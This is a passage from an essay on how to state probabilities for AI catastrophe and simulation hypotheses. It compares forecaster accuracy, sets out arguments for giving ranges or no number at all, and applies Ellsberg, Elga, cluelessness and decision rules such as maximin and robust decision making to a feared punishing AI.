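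The superforecasters made up for this on other questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

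Forecasters' accuracy also had practically no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks such as extinction. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen within a few years. It would give a low probability to any unprecedented disaster, including one that was about to occur, so its success is poor evidence for the skeptics' view that the world changes slowly.

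Later forecasts show a similar weakness on AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most over the 18 months to October 2026, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July.

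Despite their lead, the experts were sometimes far off. The median forecast in the AI Impacts survey was that AI would first solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. He had himself given only a 7% chance that it would solve a major one by the end of 2027. He thinks he and others went wrong partly because they couldn't tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so they guessed halfway between the faster and slower trends. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and the size of the economy by now, and that small effect fits the skeptics' picture better.

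Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap more than halved. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, also reports forecasts of when AI will outperform nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work. Assuming this happens this century, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

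So evidence can bring the two groups together when it arrives quickly and bears directly on the question. But the speed of AI progress explains only part of the disagreement about extinction. In another survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. This fivefold difference is far too small to explain a factor of more than 160.

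Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens tells people very little. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that setting a deadline and waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast of everyone's death. Survival is also weak evidence for the skeptics. If a 20% risk by 2100 were spread evenly over the years from 2023, only about two of the 20 percentage points would fall before 2030. A person who gave 20% would be 98% confident of reaching 2030 safely and a skeptic nearly 100%, so reaching it would favor the skeptic by a factor of only 1.02.

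Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller disasters, which people can observe and which might provide evidence about larger ones. But a disaster can only support one group's view over another's if the two groups gave it different probabilities. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event occurs, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.13, and it will provide little evidence about whether a small disaster can grow into extinction.

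Skill at one kind of forecasting question may not carry over to another. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title in earlier tournaments, and the rest earned it on a public website for geopolitical questions. Their accuracy on such questions lasts for years, but a chain estimate requires the probability of one unprecedented event given another. Results from AI forecasting systems are a reason for caution. The best systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the institute found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions.

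On the simulation question, forecasters don't have even partial results to check. Todd's scoring bears on how soon people might have the computing power and skill to simulate a mind, so it could justify raising one factor in Bostrom's formula. It is irrelevant to whether someone should regard themselves as equally likely to be any of the people in their situation, and to what prior they should give a universe full of simulations.

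## The case for giving an interval, or no number

Asking forecasters for a single number may be a mistake if nobody can tell which of them to trust about the event. Even the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

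### No past cases, no theory and no way to check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that governments shouldn't rely on probabilities of extinction from AI. They wrote that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to past cases, deriving it from a theory, or having a good forecasting record. They think none of these works for extinction from AI.

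Car insurers' estimates might change by 20% if they used a different set of past accidents, and insurers can tolerate that. To estimate risks from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these cases is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact it would take to darken the skies and ruin the world's agriculture. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event. The danger from AI depends on technological progress and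 on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

The forecaster then has to rely on their own judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people could tell from a good record whose judgment to trust. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always gives an event's true probability, and another, G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different events, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each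 would need about a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck hides most of the difference between them. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, and if all those events had true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. But those thousand rare events would still have to be similar enough to extinction from AI that skill at forecasting them carries over to forecasting extinction. Checking forecasters is therefore hard largely because there are too few past cases.

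Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments limiting people's freedom, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, based on a forecast that nobody can justify to the people affected. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They don't object to these forecasts as research, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events.

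They kept to this view in a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They did not try to quantify probabilities, and recommended reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. On their blog of the same name, they have also warned against "the false comfort of prediction".

Aryeh Englander, commenting on AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty doesn't count against both sides. The 2024 essay also claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Englander added that policies should also help if the risk is high. This is a good objection, because measures adequate for a risk of 0.01% may be far too weak for a risk of 20%.

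Another reader noted that a government couldn't decide what to do from the probability of catastrophe alone, even if the estimate were reliable. If people were certain to divert any dangerous asteroid, the probability of a disastrous impact would be close to zero, but they would still need to divert any that came. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the probability. This is especially hard to estimate for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

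### Ellsberg's urns

Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty in 1921. Forty years later, the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg showed how a single number can fail to reflect the difference. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls that are red or black in an unknown mix. If drawing a red ball wins $100, most people would rather draw from the first urn. They also prefer the first urn when the winning color is black.

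No single credence fits both choices. The first suggests that people give red less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and the second suggests the same for black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that such choices are deliberate and orderly. People don't expect the worst, but they act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. Ellsberg tried the problem on leading economists and statisticians. Some stuck to these choices after thinking them over, including Leonard Savage, whose axioms the choices violate.

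A simpler explanation for the choices may be that people suspect the other side of the bet has rigged the unknown urn. They could protect themselves by tossing a fair coin to decide which color to bet on, which would give them exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix of colors.

Many philosophers nevertheless think the two urns call for different states of belief. They describe a person's belief about the second urn as an imprecise credence, a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this to a committee whose members each have a precise credence. They all give red a 50% chance in the first urn, but their answers for the second range from 0 to 100%.

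### A range for the simulation question

Someone might give a range of 1% to 50% for the probability of being simulated. The lower end is the top of Schwitzgebel's range, and the upper end is very close to Kipping's result. When evidence arrives, they would use Bayes' theorem to update every probability in the range. Evidence that is ten times more likely if we are simulated would change the range to about 9% to 91%. Evidence that is ten times less likely would change it to about 0.1% to 9%.

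A range of 0 to 100% makes it impossible to learn from evidence, though it may seem the most honest answer for someone who has no idea. A piece of evidence that raises a starting probability of 9% to 50% would also raise one of 50% to 91%. But the range includes every starting probability, so it still includes every probability after the update and remains 0 to 100%.

A useful range must leave some values out, and someone has to justify where it ends. Lisa Randall's complaint that the simulation argument lacks well-defined probabilities applies to the ends of a range, such as 1% and 50%, as much as to a single estimate of 20%. One practical answer, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a model of belief should be only as detailed as its purpose requires, just as a calculation of the tides has to include the moon but can leave out Venus.

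A range can fail to settle what to do. Suppose the members of a grant committee have credences between 1% and 50% that this world is a simulation. They can fund a project that will do 10 units of good over the coming centuries if this world isn't a simulation and none if it is, or use the same money to do 7 units of good for people alive now in either case. The project's expected value is 9.9 units at a credence of 1%, but only 5 at 50%. Members with credences below 30% will favor the project, and those above 30% will favor helping people now.

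This is different from thinking the two options are equally good. A donor whose credence was exactly 30% would be indifferent, so raising the 7 units to 7.1 would be enough to decide the choice, but the same change would leave a donor with a range of 1% to 50% undecided.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people wouldn't have probability ranges. He begins with a case that seems to call for one, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A natural estimate of the probability that the next object is toothpaste is something like 10% to 80%.

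Suppose someone has that range for rain tomorrow and cares only about money. They learn that they will be offered bet A and then, immediately afterwards, bet B:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Suppose someone is offered two bets on a hypothesis. Bet A loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false, so taking both guarantees $5. A person with a single credence in the hypothesis accepts A if that credence is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so they always accept at least one. If their credence is instead a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. If this makes each bet optional, the person may refuse both and give up a certain $5, which Elga thinks is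 irrational.

Betting according to the midpoint of the range, 45%, would avoid this. But a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45, which is as precise as the single credence that the range was meant to replace. Another response is that anyone who refuses A must accept B. Elga replies that the possible gains and losses from B are the same whether or not the person was offered A first. If they care only about money, B can't be optional when offered alone but required after they refuse A.

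Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that his argument fails against the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Someone who follows this rule and thinks ahead knows that after accepting bet A they would also accept bet B, because the two together guarantee $5. After refusing A they would also refuse B, because B alone could have an expected value of −$7.50. They therefore accept both. However, this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning relevant information.

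Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They think it can be acceptable to let someone refuse both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a problem about decisions needn't be a problem about belief. People who can't say which of two careers is better may also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off, but this doesn't prove that one career is better or that the two are exactly equal.

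Even if Elga is right, his argument gives no reason to choose 20% over 2% or 40% as the probability of being simulated, because he allows that several precise credences may be rational on the same evidence.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

People can also be unsure which of their choices would do more good. The philosopher Hilary Greaves begins *Cluelessness* (2016) with the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people, which changes when some of them conceive children and therefore which children are born. One of those children's descendants might become a murderous dictator. But not helping could have the same result in the same way, so the two possibilities deserve equal credence and cancel out.

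Greaves thinks this reasoning fails when there are different kinds of reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. For example, insecticide-treated bednets save children from malaria, which also affects population size. Some arguments suggest that a larger population would be good and others that it would be bad, but the two sets of arguments aren't symmetric. If a donor has imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability functions, giving bednets may be better than not giving them according to some of those functions and worse according to others.

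This feels different from choosing between two equally good options, where people can pick at random without discomfort. Greaves tentatively suggests that in cases like this, it may be indeterminate which choice is permissible. But she notes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these choices without being paralyzed, so she isn't sure how deep the problem is.

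The opposing threats from Roko's AI and its rivals would be like the old lady's case if each possible AI had an exact counterpart that punished the opposite behavior. People who think Roko's AI has a simpler motive than its rivals deny that the threats match this exactly. If they are right, the case is more like the bednets.

Comparing choices is harder still when the list of possibilities is incomplete, a problem called unawareness. Even Bostrom's three alternatives turned out eight years later not to cover every case. One can add "something else" to the list and give it a probability, but how good or bad it would be is hard to estimate. Suppose a choice does 2 units of good in the cases someone has thought of, which together have a 90% probability. If its effect in the remaining 10% could be anything from 50 units of harm to 50 units of good, its expected value is between −3.2 and 6.8.

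DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this to people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. He argues that the ranges for such large-scale effects are so wide that nobody can justify preferring one choice to another on these grounds. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, adds that this doesn't make all choices equal, because people can still have other reasons to prefer one, such as honesty and compassion.

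DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether the unknown benefits or the unknown harms are larger is different from having reason to think they are exactly equal. This is a reply to critics who say the two should cancel out. Discovering a new effect can also give us evidence about the effects we haven't discovered, and we would then no longer expect those to cancel out.

Another objection is that everyday decisions also involve things nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni answers that in everyday life we often understand how our choices produce their effects, or have a record of success with similar ones. The distinction seems fair, though it has no clear cutoff. It also means that someone afraid of a future AI can still weigh the familiar harms of acting on that fear, such as lost savings and neglected friends.

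### Choosing without an agreed probability

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that policymakers needn't ask experts only for probabilities. Some decision methods don't use probabilities. The simplest is maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome. The table applies maximin to someone considering giving up their job and savings to help create a feared AI. The numbers are illustrative, and negative ones are losses.

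| | No AI punishes anyone | An AI punishes people who didn't help | An AI punishes people who helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0 | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| Give up job and savings | −10 | −10 | −1,000,010 |

Maximin recommends carrying on, because the worst outcome of doing so is slightly better. But if the person hadn't thought of the rival AI in the last column, the worst outcomes would be −1,000,000 for carrying on and −10 for giving up their job, so maximin would recommend giving it up. It would also recommend giving up the job if they imagined a rival that punished people half as harshly. Since maximin ignores probabilities, they could reverse its recommendation again and again by imagining worse and worse AIs. Pascal's mugger could exploit someone who used maximin even more easily than someone who calculated expected value.

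Robust decision making is a method for finding options that do tolerably well across many models of the world. Researchers at RAND developed it for problems with deep uncertainty. They test each option in hundreds or thousands of models, look for what the models where it fails have in common, and try to improve the option. They often measure failure by regret, the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same model.

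Carrying on has zero regret in the first and last columns of the table, but a regret of 999,990 in the middle one. Giving up the job has a regret of 10 in the first column and 1,000,010 in the last. Neither option has low regret in every column, so the next step is to ask what would make carrying on fail. An AI would need a reason to punish people for what they had already done. The person would also have to know in advance what that AI would count as helping, or giving up their job might not protect them.

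This suggests that it is better to carry on for now and reconsider if someone builds an AI whose threats people can verify. By waiting, the person gives up almost nothing and keeps the savings they would need if they later changed their mind. Waiting would still fail if an AI punished people for not having helped earlier, but giving up the job now could fail just as badly.

Robust decision making still requires judgment, because someone has to choose the models and decide what counts as tolerable. For example, an analyst who leaves out the basilisk because it seems too far-fetched has judged it improbable without saying how improbable.

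### In defense of numbers

When people state their probabilities, others can see where they disagree. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They cite this as an example of how differently people interpret the same number. But if Khan had only said she was optimistic, nobody would have discovered the disagreement.

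In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful in policy. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that these probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that governments can use them alongside scenarios.

Numbers are also easier to criticize and combine than words. Readers of the reviews of Carlsmith's report could see which premises made Thorstad's estimate so low, and someone undecided between two reviewers could average their results, which would be impossible if the reviewers had written only "quite likely" and "very unlikely".

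Ranges keep some of these advantages but are harder to score. A forecaster who answers "0 to 100%" to every question is never wrong but provides no useful information. Some scoring rules for single probabilities give forecasters their best expected score only if they report what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a proof that no rule that gives a single numerical score can do this for ranges.

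Another argument for giving numbers is that people's choices imply them anyway. If the person in the table refuses to accept a loss of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 1,000,000, they act as if accepting it would lower the probability of the larger loss by less than one in 100,000.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The same refusal is compatible with a probability of one in a million, a probability of one in a trillion, or a policy of ignoring very small probabilities. Ellsberg's subjects made choices that fit no single probability. The philosopher Mark Kaplan pointed out that someone who says "0.8" because they have to name a number may have no reason to choose 0.8.

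People can also give a range with a best guess, such as "1% to 50%, but probably around 20%". The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a model of this kind, which makes it easier to combine several people's ranges. Others can average or criticize the best guess, and see from the range how far the person would be willing to move.
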